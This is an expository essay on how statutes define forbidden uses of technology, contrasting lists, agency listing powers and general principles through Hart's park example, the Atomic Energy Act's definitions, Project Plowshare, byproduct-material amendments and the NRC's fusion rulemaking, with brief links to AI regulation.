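# Defining prohibited uses of technology: lists, discretion and general principles from the Atomic Energy Act and TSCA to AI law

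## What are the ways a law can mark off a forbidden use?

Legislatures seldom ban a dangerous technology entirely, because most dangerous technologies are also useful. Enriched uranium is used in power stations as well as bombs. A solvent for cleaning machine parts may harm a worker in a closed room but be safe in a ventilated one. So the law forbids some uses and permits the rest, and its drafters have to define which uses are forbidden. This is hard even for a settled technology, and harder for one that is still changing, because the drafters must also provide for machines, substances and methods that nobody has yet seen.

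Two American statutes offer a long record of how such wording works in practice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear materials, reactors and weapons. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial chemicals, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates under it. People who write rules for artificial intelligence have begun to look at such precedents. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched the US federal agencies for useful models. EPA scored nearly twice as high as the next agency, the Federal Reserve, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors today, ranked in the top 5%. Several of the measures behind those scores are counts of words in the federal rulebook, so the ranking is useful for deciding where to look but is little evidence of how well these agencies have done their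 jobs.

The question for all such laws is whether anyone can write a definition that never needs amending, and what it costs to try.

### Three designs

An enumerated ban lists the forbidden items or uses, and anything not on the list is lawful. People can usually tell from the list what is forbidden without a lawyer, and an official who dislikes them cannot stretch it very far. The drawback is that any new item or use, however dangerous, is lawful until the legislature acts again.

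A legislature can write the first entries on a list and give an agency a listing power, which is authority to add or remove items without a new act. Congress did this in the Atomic Energy Act with the term "special nuclear material". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions*, which codifies the Act's definitions, the term covers plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material that the Commission (originally the Atomic Energy Commission) determines to be special nuclear material.

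A principled definition states a general test that covers items nobody has named, and uses a list only for illustration, if at all. The same section of the Code defines an "atomic weapon" as a device using atomic energy whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. The definition lists no bomb designs and covers new ones as well as those that existed in 1954.

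As these examples show, a legislature need not pick one design for a whole statute. It can choose afresh for each term.

### What a definition attaches to

Drafters also have to decide whether to base a definition on a material, a device, an effect or a purpose. If the definition names a material, such as plutonium, a laboratory can settle most disputes. The Act's "utilization facility" is an example of a device. It is, roughly, equipment that the Commission has determined by rule to be capable of using special nuclear material in quantities that matter to national security, or in a manner that affects public health and safety. The reference to public health and safety makes this definition depend partly on effect. A later clause relies more on effect, letting the Commission cover naturally occurring radioactive sources if it finds that they would pose a threat similar to that of radium-226.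 The definition of an atomic weapon is based on purpose, so disputes will be about what a thing is for.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that lawmakers should define whatever causes the risk they have in mind instead of defining "AI". The cause could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as a system's ability to act physically on its surroundings.

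Laws often use a numerical threshold. Under the Atomic Energy Act, material contaminated with elements heavier than uranium counts as "transuranic waste" when their concentration exceeds 10 nanocuries per gram, or another concentration that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prescribes. Congress evidently expected that the figure might need to change. The threshold is a proxy, a measurable feature used in place of the danger the law is meant to address. Isotope content is another proxy, and computing power is the best known one in AI law.

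A proxy never matches a danger exactly. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones, and it can be both at once. Schuett gives the example of defining AI as a system able to achieve goals in the world. This definition covers game-playing programs, which don't need regulation, but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car fails to achieve its goals.

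Schuett adds that a legal definition should be precise, so that people can tell whether a case falls under it, and flexible, so that it can accommodate technical progress. The dozen or so existing definitions of AI that Schuett collected are flexible enough, since some are decades old and still usable, but they are highly vague. Their vagueness probably helps explain their flexibility, because a definition with few specifics has less that can become outdated.

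### Who applies the words, and when

People deciding whether to act have to interpret a prohibition before any agency or court does, so it matters when the prohibition gets its content. A speed limit is what lawyers call a rule, and a driver who passes the sign knows what will earn a fine. A duty to keep to a reasonable speed is a standard, and a driver may learn what it requires only from a judge. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore generally take more resources to write, and standards take more to apply. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, because both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate.

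A list of banned uses is nearly always a rule. A definition based on a general principle tends to operate as a standard, but an agency can change that by announcing beforehand what the principle requires. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, describes both arrangements. A legislature may require "safe systems" of work and leave a specialist body to specify what counts as safe in each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Or it may let individuals judge what the standard requires and have a court correct them, as English and American law does with the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others.

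In the United States the specialist body is usually a federal agency. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes how these agencies make regulations. Congress first authorises the agency to do so by statute. The agency then publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. A valid regulation of this kind binds people and courts as a statute does. Anyone it injures can normally sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded the authority Congress gave it, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. The more precisely Congress writes the statute, the less the agency has to decide, though courts also have a say in how much Congress may leave to the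 agency.

### Bans and licences

A law can forbid an activity to everyone or only to those without a licence. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) place the options on a spectrum from exemptions, where nobody needs permission because the legislature has left the activity outside the scheme, to prohibitions, where nobody can get it. Permits fall in between. Biber and Ruhl define a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, reviewable in court, to do what a statute would otherwise forbid. Such a grant need not be called a permit. The US Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate, counts certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as forms of "license".

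Permits can be general or specific. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and people may go ahead unless it withdraws the approval. Under a specific permit, each applicant must submit evidence to the agency and wait for a decision.

Whether a law requires a licence or imposes a ban affects how much harm a badly drawn definition does. If the law requires only a licence, a harmless activity that the definition covers by accident can still proceed once the agency approves it. The applicant faces paperwork and delay, which Biber and Ruhl expect to weigh most on small firms because much of that burden is the same whatever the firm's size. Under an outright ban, the same activity can proceed only if the legislature passes a new law or a judge reads the old one loosely. Licensing helps much less when the definition is too narrow, because a person whose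 dangerous project falls outside it has no reason to apply, and the agency may never learn of the project.

### No vehicles in the park

The standard example in legal theory is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, from Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which grows as people invent new things. Someone has to decide those cases, because the word's definition does not settle them.

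Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly had in mind *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) when he mentioned aeroplanes. The case concerned whether a stolen aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal theft statute. Congress had listed cars, trucks and motorcycles and then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that phrase rather well, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover aeroplanes, because in everyday speech "vehicle" brings to mind something that moves on land.

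In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) denied that a rule's words settle even the core cases. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could say whether a ban on vehicles in the park excluded the truck without asking what the ban was for. Schauer replies that the example has force only because the truck really is a vehicle; if the veterans had wanted to plant poppies, there would have been no puzzle. On this view, words do settle cases, sometimes badly. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a ban on sleeping in a railway station, meant to stop homeless people from living there. A businessman who nods off while waiting for a late train has broken the ban, while a man who has spread out a blanket for the night but is still awake has not. The ban is over-inclusive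 in the first case and under-inclusive in the second.

Now suppose that a town council wrote its park rule in 1958 and that the first electric scooter turns up sixty years later.

If the council bans cars, buses and motorcycles by name, the scooter may enter. A park keeper could argue that two wheels and a motor make a motorcycle, so even a list has a penumbra of unclear cases, but it is narrow, and most riders would know whether they were allowed in. If scooters start knocking people over, the council has to meet and amend the list. An ambulance answering an emergency in the park would also break the law, unless the council had thought to exempt ambulances when it wrote the list.

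Suppose instead that the council kept the list short and gave the parks department power to add any machine likely to disturb or endanger visitors. The scooter is still lawful on the day it arrives, but the department can propose to list it, hear from riders and walkers, and act within months, without going back to the council. It might list only scooters that can exceed a certain speed, but speed is a proxy for disturbance or danger, and the rule would encourage manufacturers to build scooters that stay just under the limit. A court would stop the department from listing paperback novels, because they are not machines likely to disturb or endanger anyone. If the department lacks the staff, evidence or will to use its power, the scooter stays lawful, just as it did under the enumerated ban.

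A principled definition might ban using any machine in a way that spoils the quiet of the park or endangers people on foot. This covers the scooter as soon as it appears, along with drones and delivery robots, and the council doesn't have to amend the rule. But riders have to guess whether their own riding is allowed. One magistrate may acquit someone who rode at walking pace and another may fine them, and a cautious person will leave the scooter at home even where it would have bothered nobody.

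General wording protects a law against new objects much better than against new kinds of harm. In 1958 the trouble with motors was noise, and a council might well have written a principle only about quiet. An electric scooter is a nuisance because it is fast and people do not hear it coming, and a principle about quiet would not cover that.

Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains this by two handicaps that anyone legislating for the future faces. The first is ignorance of fact, since no one can foresee every combination of circumstances that will arise. The second, which follows from the first, is "relative indeterminacy of aim". The chapter's example, an electrically propelled toy car, is close to the scooter. Until one appears, the council has not decided whether to give up some of the park's peace for the pleasure of children, because it has never had to. Drafters can hide this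 indeterminacy by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all. That makes the rule more predictable, but it decides future cases before anyone knows what they will involve. On this account, the choice of words can settle who decides and whether they do so before or after somebody has acted, but it cannot remove the need to decide.

Hart thought the difficulty was worse for some kinds of conduct than for others. A legislature can lay down a firm rule against killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because few other facts about a killing change how people judge it. A firm rule is harder to write for traffic in a park, where much depends on the speed, the noise, the hour and who is riding. A nuclear explosive looks much more like the killing case, but Congress faced a difficulty in 1954 because the same materials were also used to run reactors.

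## How does the Atomic Energy Act tell a weapon from a power plant?

Between 1946 and 1954, American law hardly needed to separate weapons from power plants, because the federal government kept both to itself. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission could license private devices that used atomic energy, but only after Congress had approved. The *Rulison Plaintiffs brief*, from a later lawsuit, quotes senators' explanation that such devices, "if widely used, would so multiply potential hazards" that even careful regulation would not protect the public. The Commission could not license any device that produced fissionable material, which ruled out private nuclear power because reactors running on uranium make plutonium.

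President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953 marked a change of policy, and in August 1954 Congress rewrote the entire statute. Alice Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, credits the new Act with making a nuclear industry possible and letting the United States share the technology abroad. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the Act as a model for AI because it opened the technology to private firms under a single federal regulator. Firms had less freedom than that suggests, because although they could own a reactor, the government owned all special nuclear material, including the enriched uranium in the core, until Congress repealed that rule in 1964.

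In section 1 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress declared that atomic energy has peaceful as well as military applications. Congress wanted it to contribute as much as possible to the general welfare, subject always to the "paramount objective" of defence and security. The rest of the statute had to let power companies work with much the same materials as bomb factories while reserving nuclear weapons for the government.

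### Three kinds of definition

Section 11 defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is to be a weapon or to help develop one. Atomic energy means all energy released in nuclear fission or "nuclear transformation". This includes fusion, so the definition covers hydrogen bombs as well as the bombs of 1945. It sets no minimum yield and specifies no material. It excludes any part that carries or propels the device, if that part is separable.

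The distinction depends mostly on the word "principal". Many civilian devices have some military value. A power reactor, for example, makes plutonium, and for years the Act had the Commission buy plutonium from certain licensed reactors at guaranteed prices. But a power reactor's main purpose is to make electricity, so it falls outside the definition.

Congress defined nuclear materials by list. "Source material" means uranium, thorium, any other material the Commission adds under section 61, and ores that contain any of these in concentrations the Commission sets by regulation. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium, enriched uranium, any other material the Commission adds under section 51, and any material artificially enriched with one of these.

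Congress set no minimum degree of enrichment. A note elsewhere in the U.S. Code separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20% uranium-235, but section 11 puts both in one class, even though fuel at the low end is no use for a bomb. The list is therefore an over-inclusive proxy for danger. The Commission can correct for this under section 57, which lets it exempt classes or quantities of material, or kinds of users, if it finds that the exemption would not harm national security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

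A machine counts as a production or utilization facility only after the Commission has determined that it does; the Act uses neither a list of machines nor a purpose test. A "production facility" is equipment that the Commission determines by rule to be capable of producing special nuclear material, either in quantities significant to the "common defense and security" or in a manner that affects public health and safety. Producing includes separating the material from other substances, so a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel can qualify. A utilization facility is defined in the same way for equipment that uses the material, and the definition also includes equipment "peculiarly adapted" to using atomic energy on that scale. Both definitions also cover important components specially designed for such equipment.

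The definition of a utilization facility also has an exception for atomic weapons. A bomb is a device capable of using special nuclear material in quantities that matter to national security, so without the exception it could count as a utilization facility, which the Commission has power to license.

Congress gave an unusual instruction for all of section 11, that readers should take its intent "from the words or phrases used in the definitions", which steers officials and judges away from committee reports and speeches. This works well for plutonium. It helps less with an atomic weapon, because that definition depends on a fact outside the statute, what a device is for. It helps least with "common defense and security", which the U.S. Code defines circularly as the common defense and security of the United States. The facility definitions and both listing powers partly depend on that phrase.

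### Adding a material to the list

Section 51 is the listing power for special nuclear material. To add a material, the government has to go through these steps:

1. The Commission finds that the material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy.
2. The Commission finds that listing it is in the interest of the common defense and security.
3. The President expressly assents in writing.
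4. The Commission's determination and the President's assent go to the energy committees of the Senate and the House. Until 1994 the text named a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy instead.
5. Thirty days pass while Congress is in session. Days on which either house has adjourned for more than three days do not count. The committees can shorten or waive the wait by a written resolution.

In the U.S. Code, section 61 applies this procedure to source material, except that the first finding must be that the material is essential to producing special nuclear material. If the Commission listed a new bomb fuel under section 51, it could then list the raw material for that fuel under section 61.

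The first finding is a physical test that a laboratory could more or less settle, while the second is a political judgement for which Congress had the President share responsibility. Congress itself gets only advance notice. Its committees can speed up a listing, but nothing in section 51 lets them stop it, so an opponent in Congress would have to get a new law passed within the thirty days. Congress wrote a stronger check into section 54, which deals with sending nuclear material abroad. Under that section, the Commission has to submit certain proposed amounts to Congress and then wait sixty days, and the proposal fails if both houses pass a resolution against it.

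Both listing powers only allow the Commission to add materials to those Congress named. It cannot take plutonium off the list, however harmless some future form of it might be. It can only exempt particular classes or quantities from the need for a licence.

Oddly, the Commission needs the President's assent to list a material but can decide by its own rule that a type of machine is a production or utilization facility. One reason may be that the government owned special nuclear material under the 1954 text, so listing a new material meant taking it from whoever owned it, with compensation. That cannot be the only reason, because Congress required the same steps for source material, which private parties could own. Perhaps legislators expected reactor designs to change faster than the short list of elements that can sustain a chain reaction.

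### One ban and several licences

The definitions take effect only through other sections of the Act. Section 92 makes it unlawful for any person to manufacture, transfer, acquire, possess, import or export an atomic weapon, except as section 91 provides. The current version also covers people outside the United States and anyone who knowingly takes part in developing such a weapon.

The exceptions in section 91 are all for governments. The Commission may produce atomic weapons, but only to the extent that the President has expressly consented, and the President must renew that consent at least once a year. The President may have weapons delivered to the Defense Department or authorise it to make or acquire them. The President may also approve certain transfers of weapon parts and nuclear material to allies, under strict conditions. A private company cannot apply for permission, so the rule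 is very near the prohibition end of Biber and Ruhl's spectrum from exemption to prohibition.

The ban doesn't bind the Commission, because section 11 defines "person" to cover individuals, companies, states, foreign governments and every federal agency "other than the Commission". The Commission's weapons work depends on section 91 and on the President's yearly consent.

The Act requires a licence for everything short of a weapon. Section 57 prohibits anyone from owning, possessing, transferring, importing or exporting special nuclear material without one. The Commission must refuse a licence that it finds would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Under section 53, the Commission may distribute the material only on terms that prevent any user from building an atomic weapon, and it must consider the intended use when it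 sets its licensing criteria. Officials therefore examine purpose in advance, whereas under section 92 purpose determines whether conduct is a crime.

The Act regulates source material less strictly. A person needs a licence to transfer or receive it once it has been removed from the ground, but the Commission can exempt quantities it considers unimportant.

Section 101 requires a licence under section 103 or section 104 to build, own or use a production or utilization facility, just as section 57 requires one for special nuclear material. Section 103 covers commercial plants. It entitles an applicant to a licence if the activity serves a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will use up, and if the applicant is equipped to meet the safety standards and agrees to give the Commission technical information. A licence lasts up to forty years and can be renewed. Foreign-controlled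 companies cannot have one, and the Commission must again refuse if it thinks a licence would be inimical to national security or public health. Section 104 covers reactors for medical therapy and research, which the Commission must regulate as lightly as its other duties allow.

Congress required a licence for reactors and enriched uranium instead of listing their dangerous uses, and left the Commission to judge the danger each applicant posed. Congress made that judgement itself only for weapons.

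### Sorting four objects

A kilogram of plutonium is special nuclear material because Congress listed plutonium by name, whatever the owner intends and, for this purpose, whatever the mix of isotopes. The owner needs a licence under section 53, and keeping the plutonium without one breaks section 57 even if it never leaves a laboratory shelf. It is not an atomic weapon, because a lump of metal is not a device. If someone machines it into the core of a bomb, it starts to look like part of a weapon. Section 91 refers to "atomic weapon parts" separately from weapons, while section 92 bans only the weapon. Section 92 does cover taking part in a weapon's development, though, so it would probably still apply to a person who made such a core.

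A power reactor is a utilization facility once the Commission has made a rule that covers it. The operator needs a section 103 licence for the plant and authority to hold the fuel. Because the reactor also makes plutonium, it might also qualify as a production facility. The Commission can settle the classification by rule, but for most purposes the classification makes little difference, since sections 101 and 103 treat both kinds of facility alike.

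A weapon prototype is an atomic weapon, and no licence exists for it. This is true even if nobody intends to use it, because the definition includes devices whose principal purpose is to develop a weapon. A company that called its prototype a research instrument would still have to show that the device was mainly for something else. The status of a half-built prototype with no nuclear material in it is more arguable, because it is not yet using atomic energy in any ordinary sense.

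The definition of an atomic weapon excludes a missile body that can be separated from the warhead. An aerospace firm can therefore build missiles for the Defense Department without violating section 92, even though their only use is to deliver a bomb. If the missile and warhead could not be separated, the whole object would be an atomic weapon.

A military purpose is not enough to make something an atomic weapon. The missile is one example, and the reactor in a nuclear submarine is another. Section 91 treats such reactors as utilization facilities "for military purposes", which the President can authorise the Defense Department to acquire.

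### Bombs for digging harbours

Those four objects are fairly easy to classify because each has an obvious purpose. Purpose became much harder to judge in June 1958, when the Commission announced Project Plowshare, a programme to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions. A government fact sheet from the Nevada test site lists canals, harbours, and cuts for highways and railways among these uses (NNSS, 2023).

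Berman and Hydeman, lawyers who had worked with the Commission and were enthusiastic about peaceful nuclear explosions, give the engineers' estimates in *Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1961). An explosion equal to 100,000 tons of TNT, set off about a hundred feet down, might remove 25 million cubic yards of earth and rock and leave a crater more than half a mile wide. It would cost roughly a tenth as much as ordinary digging. Planners had in mind a harbour in north-west Alaska and a sea-level canal across Central America.

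Under the wording of section 11, such a device was not an atomic weapon if the Commission built it to dig a harbour, because digging was then its principal purpose. This was true even though the device used atomic energy and could have destroyed a city.

The physicist Edward Teller, who ran the laboratory behind the project, thought the difference was physical as well. He told Congress in 1960 that peaceful explosives were related to military ones "like a passenger car is related to a tank". The peaceful ones could be big, heavy and clumsy because nobody had to deliver them to an enemy. Others were less sure. Gerald Johnson, one of the project's own scientists, reportedly said at a 1958 conference in Geneva that "any old bomb would do". Henry Smyth, a former member of the Commission, told the same congressional hearings that it took "a high degree of sophistication" to distinguish an explosive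 from a weapon that could blow somebody to pieces.

An inspector could tell the two apart by looking at them if Teller was right, but if Johnson was right, only the plan differed, and a plan can change quickly. Section 11 does not specify whose purpose counts, or when. Suppose the Commission had taken a warhead from the military stockpile and used it to dig a canal. Its "principal purpose" could be war, as its designers intended, or digging, as its users intended.

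If a digging charge was not an atomic weapon, section 92 did not forbid a mining company to own one. The exception that keeps weapons out of the definition of a utilization facility would not have applied either, so the Commission could in theory have made a rule covering such charges and then licensed them. The licence terms in section 53 bar users only from constructing an "atomic weapon". The Commission did have a duty to refuse any licence that would be inimical to national security, and it would surely have refused this one, but the refusal would have depended on its discretion rather than on the definition of a weapon.

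A formal Commission ruling on whether a Plowshare device was an atomic weapon is hard to find, if one exists. In practice, the Commission kept control of the explosives and treated the shots as its own research. The best documented case is Project Rulison, which tried to free natural gas from tight rock in Colorado by detonating a device 8,431 feet underground on September 10, 1969. The Austral Oil Company was a sponsor, and a second firm managed the programme. In *Crowther v. Seaborg*, Chief Judge Arraj (1970) found that Commission employees had carried out or supervised each step, and that both companies worked under the Commission's direction. The Commission's Division of Peaceful Nuclear Explosives was responsible for the work. In 1961 that responsibility had still belonged to the Division of Military Applications, which Berman and Hydeman observed was unlikely to reassure other countries.

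The people who sued over Rulison were worried about radioactive gas. Arraj's list of the legal and factual issues in the case did not include whether the device was a weapon. There was little reason to raise that question, because the ban on weapons did not bind the Commission. If nuclear explosives were weapons, the Commission could make them under section 91 with the President's consent. If they were not, it could rely on its research powers in sections 31 and 32, which extend to demonstrating industrial applications of atomic energy.

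The limits the Commission accepted suggest that it relied on the research powers. According to *Plowshare closer to commercialization*, an article in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the Commission could supply explosions only for research and demonstration projects, and Congress would have to amend the 1954 Act before it could sell them as a commercial service. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on bills to do that (*Commercial Plowshare Services*, 1968) and took up further bills the next year. The Act today has no section providing for such a service. Plowshare ended in 1975 after 27 tests, without digging a harbour or a canal.

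The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, has a simpler working definition. Its *Nuclear Weapon* entry, which also gives the wording of section 11, defines a nuclear weapon as a nuclear explosive configured for Defense Department use. A Plowshare charge would therefore be a nuclear explosive but not a weapon. An official can apply this test by looking at how the device was built and for which customer, without weighing one purpose against another. The test suits an agency sorting its own stock, but it would be useless against a private bomb-maker, who has no contract with the Defense Department.

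American and Soviet negotiators met the same difficulty. Berman and Hydeman report that the two sides had agreed in principle to allow peaceful explosions under a test ban, but not on how to make sure an explosion was peaceful. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by forbidding all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, whatever their purpose, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, Seaborg asked President Nixon in 1969 to fund work on excavating craters with nuclear explosives, and acknowledged that it might violate the treaty.

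Congress later used broader wording in Section 57, which now forbids anyone, including the federal government, to use special nuclear material from a licensed reactor "for nuclear explosive purposes". An engineer who dug a harbour with a nuclear charge containing plutonium from a power station would break that rule, even if the charge did not count as an atomic weapon.

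## How has the wording of the Atomic Energy Act held up since 1954?

When Congress passed the Act in 1954, the United States had no commercial nuclear power station. Congress has since had to widen the Act's definition of "byproduct material" three times, while the wording of its definition of secret nuclear information, which is a general principle, has not changed. This alone does not show that a general principle is the more durable design, because the list of bomb materials has had no additions either, and courts have seldom tested the definition of secret information.

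Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its licensing work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its weapons work went first to a short-lived successor and then to the Department of Energy.

### Byproduct material

Besides source material and special nuclear material, the Act has a class called byproduct material. In 1954 this meant radioactive material, other than special nuclear material, that results from making or using special nuclear material. Reactor-made cobalt-60, which hospitals used to treat cancer, is a typical example. The definition depended on a material's origin rather than its danger, so a hospital needed a federal licence for its cobalt-60 but not for an equally hazardous capsule of radium, because radium occurs in nature.

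Uranium mills exposed the first gap in the Act's wording. A mill crushes ore, removes the uranium and leaves a sandy waste called tailings, which holds most of the ore's radium and gives off radon gas. The Commission did not license tailings as source material because they contain too little uranium, and they were not byproduct material because their radioactivity is natural. The Commission could regulate a working mill but concluded that it had no authority over the waste once the mill closed. Meanwhile, builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, had used tailings as fill under and around thousands of buildings.

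Congress closed the gap with the Uranium Mill Tailings Radiation Control Act of 1978, which expanded the definition of byproduct material to include the wastes from extracting uranium or thorium from ore "processed primarily for its source material content". The definition still excludes waste from the same ore when a company processes it mainly for phosphate or rare earths, even though that waste may be just as radioactive.

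The next amendment, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, dealt with radium and with isotopes from particle accelerators, such as those that hospitals make for scans. Neither involves special nuclear material, so Congress had left both to the states, whose rules varied. After the attacks of September 2001, officials worried about "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, whether it came from a reactor, an accelerator or a mine. NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule, gives the amended definition. It covers discrete sources of radium-226, and material that an accelerator has made radioactive, if they were produced for commercial, medical or research use. It applies to material from before 2005 as well as after.

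Congress also authorized the NRC to list other natural sources, but required it to consult the EPA and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. For the first time, this class of material could grow without a new act of Congress.

That power did not cover the radioactive material from fusion machines, because it is not natural. The NRC and the industry had spent several years discussing whether a fusion machine counted as a particle accelerator. Even if it did, the 2005 wording covered only material that someone had produced "for use". That left out the steel in a fusion machine's walls, which becomes radioactive as a side effect when neutrons strike it. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress treated fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator and covered any material they make radioactive, whatever the purpose. It kept the "for use" condition for all other accelerators.

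These amendments all corrected the same fault: Congress had used a material's origin as a proxy for its danger. A broader definition in 1954, covering any radioactive material that might harm someone, would have made the amendments unnecessary. It would also have put radium watch dials and some kinds of rock under a federal agency responsible for the government's own nuclear programme. The narrow wording was therefore partly a decision about what to leave to the states, and Congress changed that decision only to address a particular harm or industry.

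### The list of bomb materials

The list of special nuclear materials has needed no such repairs and is still plutonium and enriched uranium, as Congress wrote it. Section 51 lets the Commission add to the list with the President's assent, but NRC's web page *Special Nuclear Material*, last reviewed in July 2023, says the agency "has not declared any other material as special nuclear material".

This is largely because few substances can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and Congress knew the practical ones by 1954. But neptunium and americium were candidates for listing. Reactors also produce them, a chemical plant can separate them from spent fuel, and they might serve as the core of a bomb.

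The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, also had to decide what to do about them. Its founding Statute contains a list much like the American one. It defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium, anything containing these, and other fissionable material that the Board of Governors "shall from time to time determine" (quoted in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, 2022 edition). The Board can add materials to the list without a president's assent.

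In April 1999 the anti-nuclear group WISE published *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, which reported a warning from David Albright, an American specialist in nuclear proliferation. Albright was concerned that a civilian plant could extract neptunium-237 and americium-241 while meeting all its obligations, and that inspectors would have no right to examine these materials. A country without nuclear weapons could build up a stock of explosive material this way. WISE expected a formal listing to take time.

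The Board decided later that year not to list neptunium or americium. Instead, it set up a separate monitoring scheme, which still operates. Under it, the IAEA collects information on separated neptunium and americium from the countries concerned, and inspectors check that plants able to separate them are running as their operators have declared. According to the glossary, people have called both elements "alternative nuclear material", although the Statute does not define either as nuclear material.

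One reason for avoiding a formal listing may have been that it would have achieved little at first. Under the standard safeguards agreement, any material the Board adds after the agreement has come into force is covered only once the country accepts the addition. Thomas Shea, an IAEA official, wrote in 1999 that 183 states had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and so accepted such agreements. A listing would have meant seeking acceptances one by one, mostly from countries with no plant that could separate neptunium, while the monitoring scheme needed only the few countries that had such a plant.

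The scientific classification was not entirely settled either. Shea put neptunium-237 among the isotopes that only fast neutrons can split, while the 2022 glossary describes it as one that neutrons of any energy can split. The disagreement did not limit the Board, because its power extends to any "fissionable" material and both sources classify neptunium-237 as fissionable.

In the United States there was less pressure to use section 51, because neptunium from a reactor is already byproduct material, since it is radioactive and results from using special nuclear material. Its owner needs a licence, although the rules for byproduct material are mainly meant to protect people from radiation rather than to prevent the theft of bomb ingredients. Section 92 would also prohibit a neptunium bomb, because Congress defined an atomic weapon without naming any material. The short list has lasted partly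 because these two broader definitions cover much of what it leaves out.

### Which category for fusion?

The Act has always applied to fusion in some way, because its definitions of atomic energy and of a utilization facility are broad enough to include it. In 2009, the Commission used the wording of the facility definition to state that it had jurisdiction over commercial fusion devices whenever they were significant to the common defense and security or could affect public health and safety. It then told its staff not to spend much effort on rules until commercial fusion was easier to predict.

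So the NRC had authority over fusion plants but no settled way to regulate them. In 2019 Congress set a deadline, requiring rules for advanced reactors, including fusion machines, by the end of 2027. The staff put three options to the Commission in January 2023:

- Treat a fusion machine as a utilization facility and apply the requirements for fission plants.
- Regulate it through the radioactive material it uses and makes, under the existing rules for byproduct material, which already cover everything from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators.
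- Start with the byproduct rules and later write criteria for moving some designs to the reactor rules.

The Commission chose the byproduct rules for fusion machines in April 2023, mainly because the hazards of the machines now under development are closer to those of an irradiator than a nuclear power station. A fusion reaction stops by itself when the conditions that sustain it fail, whereas in a fission reactor operators must act to stop the chain reaction, and engineered systems must remove heat after shutdown.

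The hazards are still considerable. Companies have told the NRC to expect roughly 5 to 10 million curies of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at a commercial site. ITER, the large experimental machine under construction in France, may hold about 40 million.

The Commission limited its decision to "near-term" machines, which it defines by their physical characteristics and not by a period of years. A near-term machine contains no fissile material and cannot sustain a chain reaction. It needs no active cooling after shutdown to contain its radioactive material, and a credible accident would be expected to give someone off the site only a low dose, for example below 1 rem, which is about a year and a half of an average American's radiation exposure. If a company proposes something much more hazardous, the staff must go back to the Commission. The NRC has in effect put a principled definition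 inside its rules to keep the lighter treatment from extending to machines that nobody has designed yet.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework*, a comment on the proposed rule, supports using the byproduct rules as proportionate but objects that the proposal mostly leaves out safeguards, even though fusion has "significant proliferation potential". The worry is reasonable, because fusion produces many neutrons, and neutrons turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The Act already covers some of this, since the operator would need a licence for the uranium and another for the plutonium, and the NRC could rule that the machine was a production facility. But these controls depend on the operator declaring the uranium or an inspector finding it, and inspectors may not look for it under rules designed around tritium and activated steel.

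The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the Commission's choice a firm basis in the statute, but the regulations have taken longer. NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* shows that the proposed rule was sent for signature in December 2024 and published on February 26, 2026, with comments due by May 27. In a March report to Congress, the NRC (2026) promised a final rule by December 2027 and expected to begin work in 2028 on a system for certifying mass-produced designs. The rule was still a proposal in early September.

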